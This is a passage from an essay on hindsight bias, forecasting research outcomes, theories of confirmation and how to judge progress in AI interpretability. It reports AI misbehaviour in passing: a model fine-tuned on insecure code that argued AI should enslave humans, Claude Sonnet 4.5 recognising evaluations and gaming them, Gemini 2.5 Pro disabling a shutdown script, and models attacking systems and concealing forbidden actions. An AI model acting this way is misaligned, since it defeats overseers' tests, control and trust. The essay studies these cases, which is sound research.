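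| Answer as if they did not know it | 9.2 points |
| Guess how people who did not know it had answered | 8.7 points |

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, people rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 if they had read that Britain won, and 4.3 if they had read no outcome. Similarly, after a discovery, people probably notice the earlier papers that pointed towards it and forget the equally reasonable ones that pointed elsewhere.

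The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful one, with 890 participants, found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a difference of only 0.12 standard deviations across all comparisons combined. The evidence is somewhat better for judgements about science. In a 1977 study, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff asked people to judge the results of experiments rather than wars. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication of that study, which succeeded with 608 participants and a difference of 0.40 standard deviations.

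In Fischhoff's original data, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds that people gave it. If a researcher would have given a finding a 20 per cent chance beforehand, doubling the odds raises that to 33 per cent and reduces the finding's surprisal from 2.3 to 1.6 bits. Even someone trying hard to be fair could make an error of this size when reconstructing an expectation years later.

"I would have predicted that" is therefore weak evidence, even from an honest person. Suppose that 90 per cent of the people who would have predicted a result say so afterwards, but so do 45 per cent of those who would not. Hearing someone say it then only doubles the odds that it is true. People can also misremember forecasts they did make. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When asked later to recall their forecasts,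 the participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

### Writing forecasts down

Researchers can avoid the problem by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the result. In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) observed that scientists often judge results by how surprising they are but have no systematic way to record what people expected. They proposed such a system for the social sciences. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes the resulting website, where a team posts a 5-to-15-minute survey and other researchers predict the team's results.

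*Predict science to improve science* suggests that forecasts could also reduce the bias against null results. A study that finds no effect is informative if most forecasters expected a large one. A team can also look at the forecasts before running its study and measure more carefully where forecasters disagree.

AI researchers have used a version of this at least once. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experiments and results, with the real ones hidden among them, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans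 and the mention of Hitler, according to a summary by Owain Evans, one of the team's leaders, reprinted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025).

Hiding the results in a list was a good idea, because respondents couldn't adjust their answers to a known outcome. But they rated their surprise rather than giving probabilities, so their answers can't be converted into bits. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans called the exercise "a little survey" and said he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted the result.

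Eighteen months later, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, called the same phenomenon "expected generalization". Using the model from before the harmful training, they measured how far its activations for each test question were from its average activations for the training prompts. After training, the closer questions got more harmful answers: the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. Before training, the two were almost unrelated.

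This doesn't show that the researchers in the survey should have known better. Li and colleagues predict which questions will get harmful answers, but the surprise in 2025 was that the harm spread beyond code at all, and nobody had yet published their distance measure. By September 2026, *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) could give a language model a checklist of known causes to judge whether training data would produce the effect, so a survey held now would measure very different expectations.

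### Forecasts from language models

A language model can also act as a forecaster. If its training data end on a known date, it can't have read about later results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models two research ideas, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. At least one idea in every test pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs, let it search older papers and compared it with 25 experts:

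| Forecaster | Test set | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 pairs on language models | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | Same 45 pairs | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | Same 45 pairs | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuned system | 1,585 pairs from several fields | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | Unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

The experts' score is a reason to be cautious about informed opinion on what was predictable. Most of them had published on the topic they were judging, yet their majority vote did no better than chance. The comparison with the system is less certain because it rests on only 45 pairs. The system got 29 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time.

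Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing. But they showed it each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25 per cent, so 52 per cent may reflect some skill.

More recent work suggests such forecasters are improving. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat much larger ones at picking the better idea. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested models on more than 2,600 experimental records from Amazon researchers. Giving the models knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting improved the rank correlation between their predictions and the results by 0.27.

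All three studies are about which method or change will work better, whereas an interpretability forecast would be about, for example, whether a linear probe can read a game board. The approach could still provide a prior for old findings as of a date before they were published. Someone could train a model only on text from before 2022, describe Othello-GPT to it and ask for the probability of each possible result. Its answer would not be a record of what researchers expected at the time, and careless wording could reveal the result. Hiding the real result among other plausible ones, as Evans's team did, would reduce that risk.

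### What counts as a prediction

A forecast shows what people expected, but philosophers of science disagree about how much a theory gains when its predictions come true. Popper emphasized risky predictions, whose success would be unlikely given everything else people know. Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes by whether they predict novel facts, meaning facts that rival programmes would not lead anyone to expect.

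Mercury's orbit is a problem for any rule that credits theories only for predicting new facts. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's general relativity gave the right amount in 1915, and most physicists considered this excellent evidence although the fact was decades old. Elie Zahar and John Worrall therefore proposed asking instead whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory. Einstein's theory had no adjustable number that he could have set to match Mercury's orbit, so the orbit counts in its favour. If a theorist adjusts a number to fit a fact, the fact can support that choice of number, but not the theory behind it.

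Deborah Mayo considers even this test indirect. For her, a claim passes a severe test if it fits the data and would probably have fitted worse had it been false. In one of her examples, a teacher calculates the average exam score of a class. The claim about the average comes straight from the data, but it passes a severe test because the calculation would almost certainly have given a different answer if the average were different.

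Bayesians have their own difficulty with Mercury, which Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

If everyone already knows the evidence E, both P(E) and P(E | H) are 1, so P(H | E) = P(H) and E does not change the probability of the hypothesis H. A common fix is to ask what probability people would have given E if they had not known it.

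### One invented finding, five verdicts

Suppose a team proposes that a language model counts open brackets along a single direction, up to some limit. Readers give this theory a 20 per cent chance. The team cites three results:

- **The limit.** Earlier papers had shown that the model makes mistakes when brackets are nested more than six deep. The team set the counter's limit at six to match.
- **Equal mistakes.** Earlier papers had also shown that mistakes are equally common with round and square brackets. The team did not use this fact, but a single counter implies it. If the theory is false, it had a 50 per cent chance of being true anyway.
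- **The extra bracket.** The team predicted that moving the activations one step along the direction would make the model write one more closing bracket, and it did. The chance of this was 90 per cent if the theory is true and 10 per cent if it is false.

| Who gives the theory credit? | The limit | Equal mistakes | The extra bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | No | No | Yes |
| Lakatos, in his early work | No | No | Yes, unless a rival predicts it |
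| Worrall | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mayo | No | A little | Yes, if the search was fair |
| Bayesian who treats known facts as certain | No | No | Yes |

All five reject the limit as support for the theory, because the team could have matched any limit. Mayo and Worrall can still accept it as good evidence for the number six, assuming there is a counter.

The extra bracket had a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, or about 1.9 bits of surprisal, and it raises the theory's probability from 20 to 69 per cent. Counting the equal mistakes as well, at a likelihood ratio of 2, raises it to 82 per cent. Whether old evidence counts, which is Glymour's problem, therefore changes the result by 13 percentage points here. That difference depends on the 50 per cent, which someone has to estimate after the fact, when the hindsight bias Fischhoff described can distort the estimate.

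Mayo's condition about the search matters most for interpretability. Suppose the team had tried 12 directions and reported the one that worked. If the theory were false and each direction still had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72. The result would then hardly support the theory, even though the team made its prediction before the experiment and outsiders might have found the result surprising.

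### What to report

Since readers will apply different standards, a paper should give them what each standard needs. This takes four short entries, which the bracket team could fill in like this:

| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Both facts about the model's mistakes were already in print. We used one of them to set the limit at six. |
| Forecast | Thirty researchers gave the extra bracket an average chance of 26 per cent before we ran the experiment. |
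| Null result | One in ten random directions also produced exactly one extra bracket. We tested only one candidate direction. |
| Nearest earlier work | Other researchers had found units that count in recurrent networks. We add a transformer and an intervention. |

A team can fill in every entry later except the forecast. If nobody collected one, the team should write "none" and give any reconstructed expectation separately, along with what it is based on.

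## Whether surprise measures progress

The total surprisal of all interpretability findings would be a poor measure of progress, even if researchers had recorded the forecasts needed to calculate it. The car circuit would count twice, once when it was published in 2020 and again when Cammarata withdrew it in 2026, although the withdrawal mostly cancelled what people thought they had learned from the publication.

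People who understand a subject well should find its results less surprising. Suppose a field runs 20 experiments with two possible outcomes each. Researchers who have no idea what will happen give each outcome a 50 per cent chance and get 20 bits of surprisal in total. Researchers with a good theory might give one outcome a 95 per cent chance each time and be right 95 per cent of the time. They average 0.29 bits per experiment, or less than 6 bits in total. The drop from 20 bits to less than 6 is progress, unless the field has moved on to easier questions.

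A field can progress by discovering unexpected facts, confirming a theory, improving its tools or finding practical uses for its results, and it can do any of these without the others. The regular shapes in Anthropic's toy model were unexpected, but Elhage's team doubted that real networks would have them. The linear representation of the board in Othello-GPT confirmed a theory, and researchers found it with an existing kind of probe.

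The J++ lens, a new version of the Jacobian lens that Anthropic described in October 2026, is an example of an improved tool. The original lens averages over many positions in a text, some of which add a lot of noise. The new version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate map for each cluster, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but Anthropic did not announce any new fact about how models reason.

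### Methods that came and went

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), among the field's harshest sceptics, wrote in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that new findings had routinely caused short-term excitement but that "none have stood the test of time". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and has criticised this kind of research for years.

One of their five examples is saliency maps. They cite a 2020 paper in which the maps barely changed after researchers randomised layers of the network. Some methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, do fail in this way, but the simplest maps passed the same kind of test when Adebayo's team ran it in 2018. Researchers still use the test.

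Another example is feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Hendrycks and Hiscott object that the images often look strange and that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The second objection has weakened since 2025, because Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 and found nearly all of its last-layer neurons readable. But Cammarata also says that weak interpretability tools made the original network look less coherent than it was, which partly supports the complaint about the method.

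Findings can also outlast the methods that produced them. The results of Bau's rotation experiment, the circles in modular addition and the linear Othello board are all still valid. However, they don't help a developer much in predicting what a commercial model will do, and Hendrycks and Hiscott say that insight into the behaviour of AI systems is missing. Their argument is much stronger against the practical usefulness of interpretability than against the truth of its findings.

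Their best argument is that leading models are too large to explain briefly. The weights of such a model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could probably have been far smaller. Any short explanation must therefore leave out rare cases, which are often where the risks are.

This resembles Lillicrap and Kording's argument, and a similar reply is that an explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to replace the whole model. Swapping "spider" for "ant" explained something about one answer without compressing terabytes of weights. But this reply doesn't help with rare cases, because nobody knows beforehand which ones need explaining.

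Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study models from the top down, using representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks helped develop. It finds patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. In practice it relies heavily on reading and adding directions, so at least one of the field's ideas, the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, has held up well enough for the field's critics to build on it.

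### Where understanding hits a wall

In 2023 Neel Nanda interpreted the record more optimistically. He argued that nobody knows how far researchers can get before networks become incomprehensible, so a reasonable person should spread their probability over many possible limits. Each success rules out some of the nearer limits, which makes the more distant ones more likely.

Suppose there are five stages: understanding single neurons, algorithms in toy networks, single mechanisms in large models, most of what a large model does, and finally its rare behaviours. The wall could come before any of these stages, or not exist. A reader who considers these six possibilities equally likely puts the chance of no wall at 17 per cent. If researchers then succeed at the first three stages, only three possibilities remain, and the chance of no wall rises to 33 per cent.

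In this model, surprise measures progress. The three successes had a combined probability of one half, or 1 bit of surprisal, and they doubled the chance that there is no wall. Each further bit of surprisal would double it again.

The obvious objection is that researchers choose what to study and publish the cases that work. Suppose that even beyond the wall, they could find an example good enough to publish 80 per cent of the time. Three published successes are then much weaker evidence:

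| Where the wall is | Before any success | After three successes | After three successes with chosen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before single neurons | 17% | 0% | 10% |
| Before algorithms in toy networks | 17% | 0% | 13% |
| Before single mechanisms in large models | 17% | 0% | 16% |
| Before most of what a large model does | 17% | 33% | 20% |
| Before rare behaviours | 17% | 33% | 20% |
| No wall | 17% | 33% | 20% |

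The successes now carry only 0.28 bits, and the chance of no wall rises from 17 to 20 per cent. The 80 per cent is invented, but whatever the true figure is, the remedy is for researchers to pick cases at random and report how many fail, as Lindsey's team did when it tried to change the rhymes in 25 randomly chosen poems.

The table also shows why someone can accept the argument and still be pessimistic. Early successes raise the probability of each remaining wall as well as the probability of no wall. Nanda later became less hopeful. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast after the 2023 argument, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead. His view is consistent with that argument, because the early successes didn't rule out a wall near the end.

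### Half an explanation or 99 per cent

The same disagreement already appeared in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Nanda and others. Nanda pointed out that the insides of a model could have been a complete mess, and that the discovery of induction heads and neurons for French text had shown they were not. The sceptics agreed that models had more structure than random networks, but thought the field needed a much higher standard.

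They wanted to know how much of a model's performance an explanation accounts for. To measure this for one component, researchers replace its output with whatever the explanation predicts, then compare the loss with two others: the loss of the intact model, and the loss when the component always gives its average output. The share explained is

(L_average − L_explanation) / (L_average − L_intact).

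For induction heads, the participants estimated that a program following the strict copying rule would recover only about 10 to 20 per cent. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 that makes the model less likely to repeat certain earlier words. Restricting the head to this job preserved 77 per cent of its effect, but restricting it to a more specific account of how it works preserved only 30 to 40 per cent.

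The sceptics argued that even 90 per cent might be too little for a whole model. Suppose that guessing from word frequencies gives a loss of 7, an older model reaches 2.1 and a newer one 2.0. An explanation that only described the older model would already account for

(7 − 2.1) / (7 − 2.0) = 98 per cent

of the newer model's performance. It would miss everything the newer model had learned to do, including anything dangerous. These losses are invented, but the sceptics gave a similar rough figure for the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and suggested a threshold of about 99 per cent.

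Nanda found this compelling but thought the important differences between models were concentrated in a few places where the better model gets something right and the weaker one does not. If so, researchers could study those places directly. He said he would be notably less optimistic if the field needed 99 per cent, because he expected models to consist largely of simple rules that interact in messy ways.

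One proposal in the dialogue would test the difference directly. Researchers would take a task that a large model does far better than a small one, work out how the large model does it, and give that explanation to the small model. If the small model then closed 80 per cent of the gap, the explanation would have captured something important. An accurate discovery could pass this test even if it surprised no one, while a surprising discovery would fail if it were irrelevant.

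### Whether the field has a paradigm

How much a finding adds also depends on what stage the field has reached. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that a mature science has a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and exemplary solutions. Most of its researchers do "normal science", which means solving puzzles within the paradigm. This continues until anomalies, results that don't fit the paradigm, build up and force a change. Before a field has a paradigm, its researchers disagree even about which questions to ask.

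Olah and Jermyn place interpretability in this early stage. They think a careful description of something new is a contribution even if it tests no theory, and that a clear signal of structure is often worth taking seriously on its own. Lee Sharkey argued in 2025 that the field already has a paradigm, much of it inherited from neuroscience, and is now running into anomalies. If he is right, the most valuable work would explain those anomalies or replace the ideas that produced them.

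If the field has no paradigm, the circle of weekdays is a newly described object, and the natural next step is to look for more shapes. If the field has a paradigm in which every feature is a single direction, the circle is an anomaly, and finding ten more circles adds little unless someone explains them. Two autoencoders can also learn different features from the same data. On Olah and Jermyn's view, this is mainly a reason to improve the autoencoders, while on Sharkey's view it is also a reason to doubt that a network has one fixed list of features.

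A result is an anomaly only if it violates an expectation that researchers share. On Sharkey's view, surprise is therefore a reasonable guide to what matters if the result is real. Surprise may have misled the field in the case of polysemantic neurons, which prompted many researchers to stop studying neurons directly and train sparse autoencoders instead. Cammarata now wants the field to return to "rapid normal science on the network itself". If he is right about the neurons, the field changed its methods because of an anomaly that had an ordinary explanation.

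Researchers share a vocabulary and admired examples, such as induction heads, which supports Sharkey's view. But they have not agreed on what counts as a good enough explanation, and informed people disagreed widely in the 2023 dialogue, as Olah and Jermyn's view would suggest. Kuhn also thought paradigms win acceptance by solving problems practitioners consider urgent. A field could therefore try to settle the matter by choosing urgent problems and seeing which methods solve them.

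### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made roughly that choice. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead start from a real safety goal, choose a proxy task (a measurable problem on today's models), and try the simplest methods first. A proxy task is good if success on it would change the researchers' minds about whether they were getting closer to the goal.

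One reason the team gave was that problems that had been hypothetical for years were now appearing in real models. Another was that partial understanding had already proved useful, while near-complete understanding still looked far away. The DeepMind team also thinks that networks combine a clear structure with a long tail of messy rules, and that the field has made little progress on the tail. In this, the team concedes much of Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases.

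The DeepMind team's most painful lesson came from sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them, mostly measuring how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given error meant for understanding a model. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team felt it had learned little about whether autoencoders could do what it hoped. It learned much more from practical tests, including the ones autoencoders failed.

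Its main example of the new approach came from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate of such behaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Lindsey's team found a direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

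Sparse autoencoders did no better here than this simple method. The DeepMind team wrote that a year earlier it would certainly have predicted that they would help. It also warned that the subtracted direction might include concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case the intervention could have caused some of the 8 per cent, though the team doubted that this had happened.

In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers did not need to look inside the model, because they found confusion in its written reasoning about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to put shutting down above everything else, the model always complied. This was useful for safety but revealed almost nothing about the network's mechanisms.

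A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models at other levels of detail.

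One practical reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to use interpretability to learn what a model was "thinking" at the time. Lindsey adds that the case for studying a model's internals has grown stronger, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

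In 2025, DeepMind's researchers were pleasantly surprised by how much they could learn from models' written reasoning. If models write down less of their reasoning, a method that examines activations could reveal less than reading that text one year and more the next, even if the method has not improved.

### What a usefulness standard misses

A usefulness standard favours methods that beat simple alternatives on problems people already recognise. It helps researchers stop unproductive work, and it would have shown much earlier that better reconstruction was not making autoencoders much more useful. It is less reliable for judging work that might prove useful later or that reveals a problem nobody has thought to test for.

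*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that research on a model's internals must compete with methods that don't have its overhead. The research that survives is whatever outperformed those methods, which may not be what produced the most understanding. A commenter on DeepMind's announcement objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and might never have started if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

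The DeepMind team accepted that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but said its members disagreed about how many. It thought such work was already overrepresented because researchers enjoy it. It also accepted proxy tasks that test understanding, such as predicting an intervention's effect before trying it, so its standard is broader than immediate usefulness. A list of great scientists who succeeded by following their curiosity leaves out everyone who did the same without success.

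It is harder to know when a proxy task has stopped measuring the real goal. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that only notices when a model openly says it should lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that lies more carefully. The team recommends that researchers regularly look for such failures, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a largely favourable review, objects that the team doesn't explain who should do this, when, or how.

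Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 show why that matters. The tests were a proxy for good behaviour, but the model could recognise them, so good results no longer indicated good behaviour. The result attracted attention because a rate of exactly zero looked suspicious. If the rate had fallen to a more believable 3 per cent, people might have taken it as an improvement. Surprise was useful here because it alerted researchers that something they relied on might be wrong.

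Christopher Potts of Stanford University defended the search for understanding on practical grounds in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), arguing that analysis had often led to better models. Zeiler and Fergus used their method for visualising networks to design a leading image classifier in 2013. The discovery of induction heads helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to transformers. Studying how transformers represent word order helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts compared doing AI without theories to structural engineers deciding that they don't need models of wind.

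Some of these examples count as interpretability only under a broad definition. Potts includes informal study of how networks behave, which most engineers would do anyway, so the list doesn't show that the field's specialised methods were necessary. Induction heads are the best example, because researchers found a mechanism inside one kind of network and used it to improve another.

Potts was less positive about safety, where he could not name a success story in August 2025. When an update made GPT-4o extremely flattering, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a feature to find the cause. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests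 begin to fail. Within months, the tests of Sonnet 4.5 failed in a similar way.

Neurons also show that an approach can become useful after most people have given up on it. Judging by OpenAI's 2023 scores, there was good reason to stop funding work on them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons generally detect harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model.

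Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. The models scored lower on a standard test of that knowledge, but evidence from the neurons indicated that most of the training methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it.
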